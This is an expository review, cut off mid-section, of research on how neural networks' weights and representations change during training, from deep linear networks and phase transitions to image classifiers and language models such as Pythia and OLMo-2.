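# How the internal structure of neural networks changes during training: findings from vision and other domains, and their tests on language models

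## What changes inside a network during training, and how it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, uses its weights to compute weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are called the activations of the layer's units, or neurons. Before training, the weights are random and the network's outputs are useless.

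Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. Gradient descent uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats. Computing the loss on all the data at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners use a small random batch of examples each time, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One full pass over the training data is called an epoch.

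Studying how a network changes during training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in the run. It also helps to have more than one seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, because a change that appears under one seed may be an accident of that run. This is hard to check for large language models. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, says that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. *PolyPythias* (2025) is an exception, adding 45 runs to the Pythia suite of language models for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

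A convolutional image classifier takes the pixels of an image and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". Its layers slide small grids of weights across the image, so the same detector (for an edge, say) works at every position. Later layers combine the results over larger and larger areas.

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and usually also blocks that process each position separately. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss as the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The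 loss at a single position is 0.69 if that probability is one half and 6.9 if it is one in a thousand.

### Weights, representations and modules

The most direct way to track training is to measure the weights. The growth of their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, over a series of checkpoints is about the simplest record of training. *Emergent Structures and Training Dynamics in Large Language Models*, a survey by Teehan, Clinciu and colleagues (2022), describes work by Merrill and co-authors on this growth in transformers. As the norm rises, the attention heads saturate, meaning that they put practically all their attention on the positions with the highest scores. The norm can therefore reflect a change in how the network works, but by itself it shows only that the weights have changed, not what the network now computes. Comparing two networks weight by weight is even less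 informative, because reordering the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, changes the arrangement of the weights without changing the network's behavior.

Researchers measure representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in a layer. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to read some property of the input from those activations. To test for part of speech, for example, researchers feed a frozen network sentences whose parts of speech are known, record the activations in one layer, and train the probe to predict the part of speech from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains that information in a form a simple model can read. Repeating this at every checkpoint gives a curve that shows when the information appeared.

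Probe results can be misleading. Teehan and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes on an untrained network scored surprisingly close to probes on a trained one. Those on the trained network scored clearly higher only when the probes had little data to learn from. Hewitt and Liang proposed adding a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. Without a comparison of this kind, a rise in probe accuracy during training is weak evidence that the network has learned what the probe tests for.

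A module is a group of units defined by either its structure or its function, and the two definitions may not give the same groups. A structural module is a group of units strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. Clusterability measures how well a network's weights divide its units into such groups. A functional module is a group that the network needs for one kind of task and not for others. The simplest test for a functional module is ablation, which sets the group's activity to zero and measures which tasks the network then performs worse on.

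In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra points out that ablation can also mislead. A neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so switching it off at the end of training damages performance for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's supposed job. She also cites image classifiers, where individual neurons often respond strongly to only one class. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to keep such neurons from forming, which suggests that the classifiers did not depend on them. She argues for looking at timing as well, because if a structure is responsible for an ability, one would expect the two to appear together during training.

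### The meanings of "phase transition"

Measurements over checkpoints sometimes show long plateaus and then a sudden change, which papers often call a phase transition. The term comes from physics, where it has a strict meaning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) gives the example of water and vapour, where the density jumps as temperature or pressure varies, although the forces between molecules vary smoothly. Temperature is the control parameter, the setting being varied, and density is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the phases.

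Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, note that a phase transition, strictly defined, exists only in the limit of a very large system, a condition that looser uses of the term tend to drop. In a finite system every quantity changes smoothly, though the change may be steep. They study a single attention head that learns to copy the previous token. The control parameter is the amount of training data, and the order parameter is the strength of the "look one step back" pattern in the head's attention. With few training sequences, the best solution spreads attention almost evenly over the text. At about 300 sequences in their set-up, a strong copying solution becomes better, and the optimum jumps to it. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero.

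The jump depends on softmax, the function a standard head uses to turn attention scores into proportions. When Lavie and colleagues replaced softmax with a linear rule, the jump disappeared. Instead, a second-order transition came first, and the copying pattern then developed gradually.

The Bayesian sense of the term concerns an idealised learner that follows no path through training at all. Given the data, it assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, and the question is where most of the probability lies. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use a formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models such as neural networks. Leaving out smaller terms, each candidate solution has a free energy

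F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss surface is around the solution (lower means effectively simpler). The solution with the lowest F holds most of the probability. Some invented numbers show what happens. Let solution A have a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, and let B be more accurate and more complex, with a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 4. At 100 examples F is about 19 for A and 23 for B, so A wins. At 1,000 examples it is about 114 against 78, and B wins. The switch falls at roughly 215 examples. This is a phase transition over data quantity, and training time does not enter into it. The copying head of Lavie and colleagues fits both the physicist's sense and the Bayesian one, since their theory is Bayesian and the amount of data is the setting they vary.

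In its loosest use, "transition" means any sudden change in a training curve. Chen and colleagues call such changes dynamical transitions and describe their formal status as "elusive". They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies each one, with supporting evidence from one small model. Hoogland and colleagues, who build on the same theory, describe the relationship as an analogy and note that Bayesian inference differs from actual network training in many ways.

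Several authors warn that "phase transition" is often a metaphor. Hong and Hong cite a review by Bahri and co-authors for the point that deep learning runs far from thermal equilibrium, so the term refers to a qualitative change of regime rather than a literal phase transition. Hong and Hong themselves use the term loosely. They train one 3.6-million-parameter transformer on Shakespeare, character by character, and interpret simultaneous shifts in word length and vocabulary as a transition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, similarly object to calling sudden jumps in benchmark accuracy "emergence", because they think the jumps have little to do with the technical concept.

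Some jumps in a model's score come from the scoring method. If a model must get four digits right to earn any credit, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score climbs from 6% to 66%. Part of the debate over sudden abilities in larger models is about this effect.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a steep curve at one system size does not establish a phase transition. The test it proposes is to enlarge the system without changing its kind, then check first whether the change sharpens with size, next whether the curves for different sizes cross at the same value of the control parameter, and finally whether the fluctuations between runs keep growing with size or level off. The paper applies this test to grokking, in which good performance on unseen data arrives long after the network has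 fitted its training data. The task was modular addition, with the modulus as the system size and the share of all possible sums used for training as the control parameter. With 13 sizes, 10 shares and 50 seeds, the first sweep for addition alone took 6,500 runs. The curves crossed at a share of about 0.39 (0.42 in a finer follow-up), and the fluctuations favoured a real transition over the one simple smooth alternative tested. The results did not settle whether the transition is first-order or second-order. Such a sweep is impractical on a large language model, which is one reason why "phase transition" is mostly used loosely in that field. A claim about a phase transition should at least state whether the change occurs along training time, data quantity, or a setting such as the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent).

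### What Teehan and colleagues asked for

The survey by Teehan and colleagues appeared in May 2022 at a workshop on building large language models. It covers two bodies of work that had little contact. The first, already large, used probes to identify which linguistic features language models represent and, to some extent, when they learn them. For example, models learn parts of speech before information that depends on longer stretches of text, such as topic. The second examined how networks themselves are organised, mostly in computer vision or in neural networks generally. The survey discusses only one structural change in language models during training, the growth of the norm.

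Teehan and colleagues stressed the lack of research on functional units, parts of the network that gather related functions together. They proposed repeating two findings from vision on language models. The first is branch specialisation, which Voss and co-authors found in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Where the architecture splits a layer into parallel branches, related features collect in the same branch. The second is weight banding, a uniform pattern that Petrov and co-authors described in the final-layer weights of many vision models. Teehan and colleagues wanted to know whether language models contain functional units specific to language, and whether these units support the linguistic features that the probes detect.

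Branch specialisation is easier to look for in language models than weight banding is. Petrov and co-authors traced weight banding to choices in the architecture and connected it with the preservation of spatial information. A language model has no image plane, so it is not obvious what a replication would look for. Whether branches specialise is a question that makes sense for any network with parallel parts, including a transformer with its attention heads.

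### Why a finding from vision might not carry over

Image classifiers typically train for many epochs, often well past the point where they make no errors on the training data. Language models train on their data a few times at most, and frequently about once. Changes that occur only after a network has fitted its training set may therefore never occur in a language model.

Next-token prediction also differs from ordinary classification as a task. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) treats each distinct token as a class and lists the differences. Its training set of simple children's stories has 29,233 classes, with an average of 16,000 examples per class and a standard deviation of more than 32,000. The same text can also be followed by different tokens. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those, so no amount of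 training can bring the loss on such data to zero.

Many vision results come from plain SGD, whereas language models almost always train with Adam, an adaptive optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trace much of Adam's advantage to word frequencies. Rare words collectively make up a large part of any text, and SGD makes very slow progress on them.

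Their best evidence comes from images. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping a barcode in the corner of existing pictures. On the original set, gradient descent and Adam both drove the loss to zero. On the altered set, Adam learned both the original and new classes, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half the images. An apparent difference between vision and language can therefore be a difference in class frequencies, which experimenters can vary. However, *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) cites work in which carefully tuned SGD performs about as well as Adam when batches are small.

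Architecture and scale are harder to isolate. A convolutional layer combines inputs from a small neighbourhood, using the same weights at every position, while an attention head can combine inputs from any position available to it and weights them by content. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has about 3 million parameters, and Wu and Papyan's largest has 205 million. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, about 850 times as many as Wu and Papyan's largest. Hoogland and colleagues expect that changes that look abrupt in small models may be more gradual in larger ones.

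Given so many differences, similar training curves are poor evidence that two networks are changing in the same way inside. A finding transfers only if the same measurement, made on a language model, shows the same pattern. (Transfer here is unrelated to transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task.) If researchers had to alter the measurement to fit language, a match supports only the altered version of the finding. This happens, for example, when a vocabulary is too large for a geometric arrangement that ten classes can reach. A positive result on a model of 3 million parameters applies only to models of about that size until someone repeats it on larger ones. If nobody has made the measurement on a language model, the finding is untested rather than failed.

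## Deep linear networks: patterns learned one at a time

The simplest network that learns in distinct steps is a deep linear network. It has several layers of weights but no non-linear function between them, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Because the product of two matrices is itself a matrix, one layer could compute anything that two can. Depth still changes how the network learns, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

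The analysis begins with the correlations between inputs and outputs. The correlation between an input and an output is the product of their values, summed over all training examples. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits the matrix of these correlations into independent patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value s gives the strength of that link in the data.

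Under the right starting conditions the patterns do not interfere with one another, and two numbers are enough to describe what the network knows about each: a weight w1 from the input into the hidden layer, and a weight w2 from there to the output. Their product a = w1·w2 is the strength that the network has learned so far. Gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, gives

τ dw1/dt = w2(s − a) and τ dw2/dt = w1(s − a),

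where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. Each layer's speed of change contains the other layer's weight as a factor, so when both weights are tiny, both barely move. If the layers are balanced (w1 = w2), the two equations combine into τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). The solution, starting from a small value a0, is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0).

This is an S-shaped curve. At first a grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so stronger patterns pull ahead quickly. Growth then levels off as a approaches s. A single layer lacks this feedback and obeys τ da/dt = s − a, so a grows fastest at the start, and every pattern covers the same fraction of its distance to s in the same time.

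Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, and set τ = 1 and a0 = 0.001. The formulas give these times for each pattern to reach a given share of its final strength:

| Network and pattern | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, s = 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Two layers, s = 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| One layer, either pattern | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

When the strong pattern reaches half strength in the two-layer network, the weak one is still below 1%. Between times of about 1.3 and 2.35, both patterns barely change and the loss is nearly flat. With a smaller starting value, a0 = 0.000001, the two patterns reach half strength later, at 1.90 and 6.91, but each still takes exactly as long to rise from 10% to 90%. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateaus without changing how long the jumps take.

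The exact solution requires white inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated with one another and equal in variance. It also requires small, balanced starting weights and a separate direction in the hidden layer for each pattern. Small random weights do not meet the last condition, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that the formula still described the learning curves well. It also fit reasonably well for a non-linear network that used the tanh function and learned 32 inputs with 1,000 features each, though they cautioned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

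### Broad categories before species

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied the solution to the way children acquire concepts. Their network is given the name of a living thing and learns to output its properties. A slightly enlarged version of their example has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. All four grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark, petals). The decomposition gives a pattern common to all four with strength 2.65, a pattern that separates animals from plants with strength 1.73, and two patterns with strength 1, one separating canary from salmon and the other oak from rose. With τ and a0 as before, the first pattern reaches half strength at about 1.49, the second at 2.15 and the last two both at 3.45, so the network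 distinguishes animals from plants well before it can tell a canary from a salmon.

In between, the deep network partly predicts that a salmon can fly, although no training example contains this error. The prediction is a sum over the patterns, in which "living thing" and "animal" each contribute up to +0.25 and "canary rather than salmon" contributes up to −0.5. The network learns the negative term last, so the prediction rises to about 0.38 at t ≈ 2.6 before falling back to zero. In a one-layer network, the three terms grow in proportion, so they cancel throughout training. Saxe and colleagues compare the deep network's mistake to false beliefs that children sometimes hold for a while, such as that worms have bones.

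To check that the order did not depend on a hand-made table, they generated data by letting features mutate at random down an evolutionary tree. Broader branches again had larger singular values, so the network learned them sooner. In an earlier simulation, a non-linear network trained on data about plants and animals had also learned the broader distinctions first.

The order follows the strength of a pattern, though, and breadth matters only because broad distinctions usually account for more of the data. If the categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, are different enough from one another, the patterns that separate them gain larger singular values, and the network has an advantage in learning them. Some categories are too weak to learn at all. For a category of K_o items and K_f features hidden in noisy data on N_o items and N_f features, Saxe and colleagues define its coherence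 as

C = SNR · K_o·K_f / √(N_o·N_f),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. The network learns nothing about a category with C of 1 or less. The threshold is lenient: 40 items sharing 40 features, among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, have a C of about 1.26 when the SNR is 1.

### Plateaus as visits to saddle points

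A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Setting all the weights to zero gives a saddle point, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. Any point where the network has fully learned some patterns and has zero weight on the others is also a saddle point. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, half the squared error is 8.5 when all the weights are zero, 0.5 when the network has learned only the stronger pattern, and zero when it has learned both. Linear networks have no local minima other than the best solutions, so saddle points can delay gradient descent for a long time but don't trap it.

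*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to networks with non-linear units, convolutions and attention. It treats a layer as a sum of units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. A wide layer can compute the same function as a narrower one, for instance if some of its units have zero weights or are copies of others. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the gradient is zero at some setting of the narrower network's weights, it is also zero at the corresponding setting of the wide network's weights. They also prove that training preserves the match between the wide layer and the narrower one. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical until some disturbance separates them. Training can then move from one saddle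 to the next, adding one effective unit each time. The solutions increase in rank (the number of independent patterns) in a linear network, in the number of kinks in a network of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), and in the number of heads in an attention model. Simplicity here means having few effective units, which differs from its meaning in work on the order in which networks learn the statistics of their data.

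Similar staircases can have different causes. In linear networks, the stages come from the data. The strongest pattern outgrows the others, and the stages of two patterns merge if their strengths are nearly equal. In linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax, Zhang and colleagues trace the stages to chance differences in the starting weights, which give some heads a lead. So heads in a transformer that develop one after another are not necessarily learning patterns in order of strength.

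The theorems prove that the saddles and the paths connecting them exist. Zhang and colleagues give heuristic arguments that training follows these paths in two-layer models, and support them with simulations of a wider set of architectures. They also note that the same architectures can have smooth learning curves when initialised differently.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses how a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at zero. In a deep linear network, every layer is close to rank one at that moment. In the ReLU network, the fastest way out makes only the later layers nearly rank one, and Bantzis and colleagues construct a dataset for which the first layer needs rank two. The guaranteed gap between a layer's largest singular value and the rest grows only with the fourth root of the layer's position, so a layer sixteen times deeper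 has twice the guaranteed gap. They conjecture that later saddles follow in a similar sequence.

In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They added an L2 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and raised its strength in small steps, training the network to convergence at each one. The error made five pronounced jumps, and at each jump the network lost its accuracy on particular digits. Three networks with different solutions at zero penalty produced error curves that coincided. Near the fourth jump, the error surface curved downwards in at least one direction, which indicates a saddle on the penalised loss.

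These phase transitions occur as the strength of the penalty changes, and every point on the curves is a fully trained network. The experiment supports the idea that saddles separate solutions with different numbers of usable classes. It does not establish that a network in ordinary training moves from one of those saddles to the next, or that it learns the digits in the reverse of the order in which the penalty removes them.

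### Singular values and norms in larger networks

Nearly every condition behind the exact solution fails for a language model. Its inputs are far from white, since some tokens are much more common than others and neighbouring tokens are correlated. Its loss compares probabilities, so a pattern has no fixed strength at which it must stop growing. The softmax makes attention non-linear. Adam weakens the link between a pattern's strength and how fast it is learned, as it did for the rare classes in Kunstner and co-authors' experiments. Most models are also trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and works much like an L2 penalty.

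The random starting weights also affect when a pattern appears. A newly initialised weight matrix has a range of singular values produced by chance, and a learned pattern stands out only once its own singular value rises above that range. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this happens in a one-layer linear network that learns a single pattern of strength 1. With learning rate ε, each step multiplies the random part of the weights by 1 − ε, and after t steps the learned part is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. For a square matrix whose random part starts with a spread of σ, the pattern separates from the random part once (1 − ε)^t falls below 1/(1 + σ). With ε = 0.01, this takes 69 steps if σ is 1 and 138 if σ is 3.

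Park and colleagues call this separation a phase transition. It occurs during training, but whether it occurs depends on the learning rate and the spread of the starting weights. Before the separation, the network has already learned part of the pattern, even though none of its singular values stands out. If the learning rate is too high, isolated singular values can also appear that have no relation to the pattern. Park and colleagues report broadly similar behavior in deep non-linear networks trained on real data.

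The exact solution starts near zero and adds patterns one by one, so the rank of the network's overall map rises. A real weight matrix, however, starts with all its singular values contributing, so its effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter) falls if a few of them grow far beyond the others. Yunis (2026), in the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, finds such a fall in convolutional image classifiers, image generators, recurrent speech recognisers and transformer language models. The fall is larger with weight decay. The singular vectors with the largest singular values also settle earlier than the rest.

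The match with the linear theory is therefore loose. Saxe and colleagues tested their formula by projecting the network's input-output map onto the patterns in its data and measuring how long the network took to learn each one. A falling effective rank shows that a few directions come to dominate a matrix, but not whether each grew at a speed proportional to its strength in the data.

Weight decay may even cause the dominance. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the query matrix, one of the matrices from which attention computes its scores, in small transformers. On a task using strings of brackets that must balance, the three largest singular values started almost equal, at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps with weight decay, the largest value in one run was 1.24 and the second largest was below 0.001. Without weight decay, the top values stayed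 close together. The difference was smaller but in the same direction on SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into actions. In both tasks, most of the separation came after the model had begun to generalise. In a deep linear network, by contrast, the patterns separate while the network is learning them, and no weight decay is needed.

The norm of the weights also departs from the linear model, where it levels off once the network has learned every pattern. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020), Merrill and co-authors found that the norm of T5, a transformer from Google, grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so it doubled when the number of steps quadrupled. Steps of constant length at right angles to the current weights would give this curve, because by Pythagoras's theorem each step adds the same amount to the square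 of the norm. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that if a network's norm grows without limit, its attention heads approach full saturation.

In some transformers, the weight norm stops growing partway through training. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, follows five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters through checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. In the blocks that process each position separately, the norm rose quickly, peaked between about 20,000 and 40,000 steps of roughly 143,000, and then declined. The decline was smaller in larger models, and in the largest the norm nearly levelled off. Conjecture suspects that weight decay caused the decline, but did not train a model without it.

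The post also shows that singular values change differently in different matrices, so a single description such as "the effective rank falls" leaves out these differences. In the blocks that process each position separately, the singular values fell into a steep, roughly power-law curve by the first checkpoint and then changed little. The attention output matrix kept a nearly random spectrum until the end of training. Some of the matrices that feed attention developed a few outlying singular values, which kept growing late in training.

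Conjecture's and Yunis's findings on timing can both be true, even though Conjecture found that the singular directions came to resemble their final form only near the end of training. Conjecture used a strict test, listing the 20 tokens most closely associated with each of the top 30 directions and counting exact matches with the final lists. These directions could meet that test late and still settle earlier than weaker ones. Also, when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their directions a long way, so unstable directions do not necessarily mean that the network is still reorganising what it computes.

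### Three phases in the representations of language models

The weights show what a network could do with any input, including inputs that never occur. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the representations that real text produces. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo-2, an open family of models from the research institute AI2, and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage. Some directions in this space carry more of the variation between passages than others. If p_i is the share that direction i carries, the effective rank is

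exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four directions with equal shares give 4. If one of the four carries 97% and the others 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

The loss fell steadily, but the effective rank went down, up and down again. During the short learning-rate warm-up, the representations collapsed onto a few directions. They then spread out, and the effective rank grew two- to threefold, in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase that followed, the variation concentrated in the leading directions again. The sequence appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the last one. The number of phases may vary, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 showed signs of another expansion and compression late in its run.

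To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. Agreement with the lookup model rose during the expansion and peaked towards its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout the expansion and the compression. On TriviaQA, where the model has to supply a fact itself, most of the gain came during the compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns short-range word statistics during the expansion and long-range context during the compression, but they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

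One of their ablations is a reason not to read too much into the leading directions. When they kept only the top ten, accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 22% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and from 97% to 16% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Removing the top directions instead made little difference. In a deep linear network, the strongest patterns account for most of the reduction in error, but in these models most of the usable information apparently lies outside the directions with the most variation, even in the phase when those directions become more dominant.

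The effective rank keeps changing after pretraining, and whether it rises or falls depends on the training method. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose during fine-tuning on example answers and during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solved more after reinforcement learning than before it when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256. This is consistent with the model producing a narrower range of answers after reinforcement learning, though the link to effective rank is again a correlation.

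To explain the phases, Li and colleagues used a model almost as simple as the one Saxe and colleagues solved. One linear layer produces features and a second scores the classes, but the model is trained with cross-entropy, the same logarithmic loss used for language models. All three phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since token frequencies are skewed and vocabularies are far larger than the layers are wide. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, the effective rank rose and then levelled off, much as it does in the deep linear network.

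With both in place, the model separates the common classes first, and the representation expands as the model grows more confident about them. It learns the rare classes later, when no free dimensions are left. Directions grow in proportion to their current size, the same feedback that makes the network learn strong patterns first in the exact solution. Most of the new information therefore goes into directions that are already large, and the effective rank falls. The toy model has no attention or non-linear features, and Li and colleagues leave the extension to full transformers for future work.

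## Image classifiers: lower layers and simple statistics first

A deep linear network learns strong patterns before weak ones, and its layers grow together. Image classifiers have many non-linear layers, so some layers may reach their final form before others, and a classifier may use simple statistics of the images before complicated ones. Researchers have found evidence of both in image classifiers and have looked for both in language models.

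### Comparing a layer with its final state

To find out when a layer stops changing, researchers need to compare its activations at two checkpoints. Comparing them neuron by neuron works badly, because the same information can be in one neuron at one checkpoint and spread over several at another. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis, a method that ignores such rearrangements.

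The method begins by running a fixed set of inputs through the network. Each neuron produces one number per input, so over 10,000 inputs a neuron amounts to a list of 10,000 numbers. A layer is the set of its neurons' lists, together with every weighted sum of them. The comparison of two layers then takes three steps:

1. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in each layer along which activity varies most. The method keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variation and discards the rest, which is mostly noise.
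2. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one weighted sum of directions from each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.
3. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. Three pairs with correlations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.7.

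Raghu and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was a residual network, which has shortcut connections that carry activity past some layers. The researchers compared every layer at a series of training steps with every layer at the end of training. In both networks, layers nearer the input generally reached their final form earlier, except for the very top layers.

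If the lower layers settle early, training them should be unnecessary after that point. Raghu and colleagues tested this by freezing layers one at a time from the bottom up. In the convolutional network, each layer trained for a share of the total time equal to its position divided by the number of layers, so the third layer of a ten-layer network would freeze after 30% of training. The residual network followed a similar schedule, but whole blocks of layers were frozen together. Averaged over ten runs, both networks did better on new images with freezing than without. Freezing also saved computation, because a frozen layer needs no gradients. The test shows that the lower layers don't need late training, but it doesn't show whether they would have stopped changing if they had kept training.

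### Communities of examples

Another way to follow a layer is to ask which images it treats as similar. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, turned each layer into a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point was a test image, linked to the three images whose activations in that layer were most like its own. In graph theory, a community is a group of points with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Lu and colleagues took the image classes as the communities and calculated the modularity

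Q = (share of link weight inside classes) − (share expected by chance).

With ten classes of equal size, Q is about 0 if the links ignore the classes and 0.9 if every link stays inside a class.

These communities are groups of examples, and a high Q means that the layer gives similar activations to images of the same class. Q does not measure whether the weights divide the neurons into modules.

Lu and colleagues saved two image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, after each of the first 30 epochs. Modularity in the shallow layers hardly changed, while in the deep layers it rose almost in proportion to accuracy. The shallow layers may still have been learning. An edge detector is useful for every class, so a shallow layer can improve without bringing images of the same class closer together.

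Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, used a different kind of graph. They approximated each image's activations by a weighted sum of the activations of a few other images, and used the weights as links. Across several architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and on the 100-class CIFAR-100, modularity levelled off earlier in shallow layers than in deep ones. The shallow layers' graphs also approached their final-epoch form earlier.

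Their training schedule cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value every 30 epochs. At each cut, the graphs jumped towards their final state, and the jump was larger in the deep layers. The timing of the cuts therefore partly determines when a deep layer settles.

### Weaknesses of similarity scores

The timing also depends on the measure. Saini and colleagues repeated their comparison with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers by the similarities each assigns to pairs of inputs. Linear CKA showed the same bottom-up order more cleanly, but all the layers approached their final state much faster than under the graph-based measure.

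Raghu and colleagues explain why they did not use CCA by itself. Suppose layer A has 50 useful directions, layer B has the same 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful directions. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations between A and B, and also between A and C, although A contains everything useful in B and only a quarter of what is useful in C. Removing low-variance directions first exposes the difference, because B shrinks to about 50 directions and C does not. The average correlation is still 1 in both cases, because it is taken over the directions of the smaller layer, so a reader also needs to know how many directions each layer kept.

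Another weakness of the average is that it counts every direction that survives the 99% cut equally, even one with a hundredth of the leading direction's variation. CCA also needs many more inputs than directions to give a meaningful score. With 500 inputs and 500 neurons whose responses are linearly independent, some weighted sum of the neurons can reproduce any list of 500 numbers, so CCA gives a perfect score whatever the neurons are compared with.

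Finally, all these curves measure how close a layer is to its own final state, so a layer that training barely changes scores high from the start. The curves therefore cannot show whether lower layers settle first because they learn quickly or because they have less to learn.

### From linear classifiers to higher-order statistics

The other kind of order concerns what the whole network has learned. A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success such a classifier could explain at each stage of training. Comparing accuracies would not answer this, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and succeed on different images. They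 used mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. With F for the network's prediction, L for the linear classifier's prediction and Y for the true label, the explained part is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

The first term is how much you can learn about the label from the network's prediction. The second is how much you can still learn about the label from that prediction if you already know the linear classifier's prediction.

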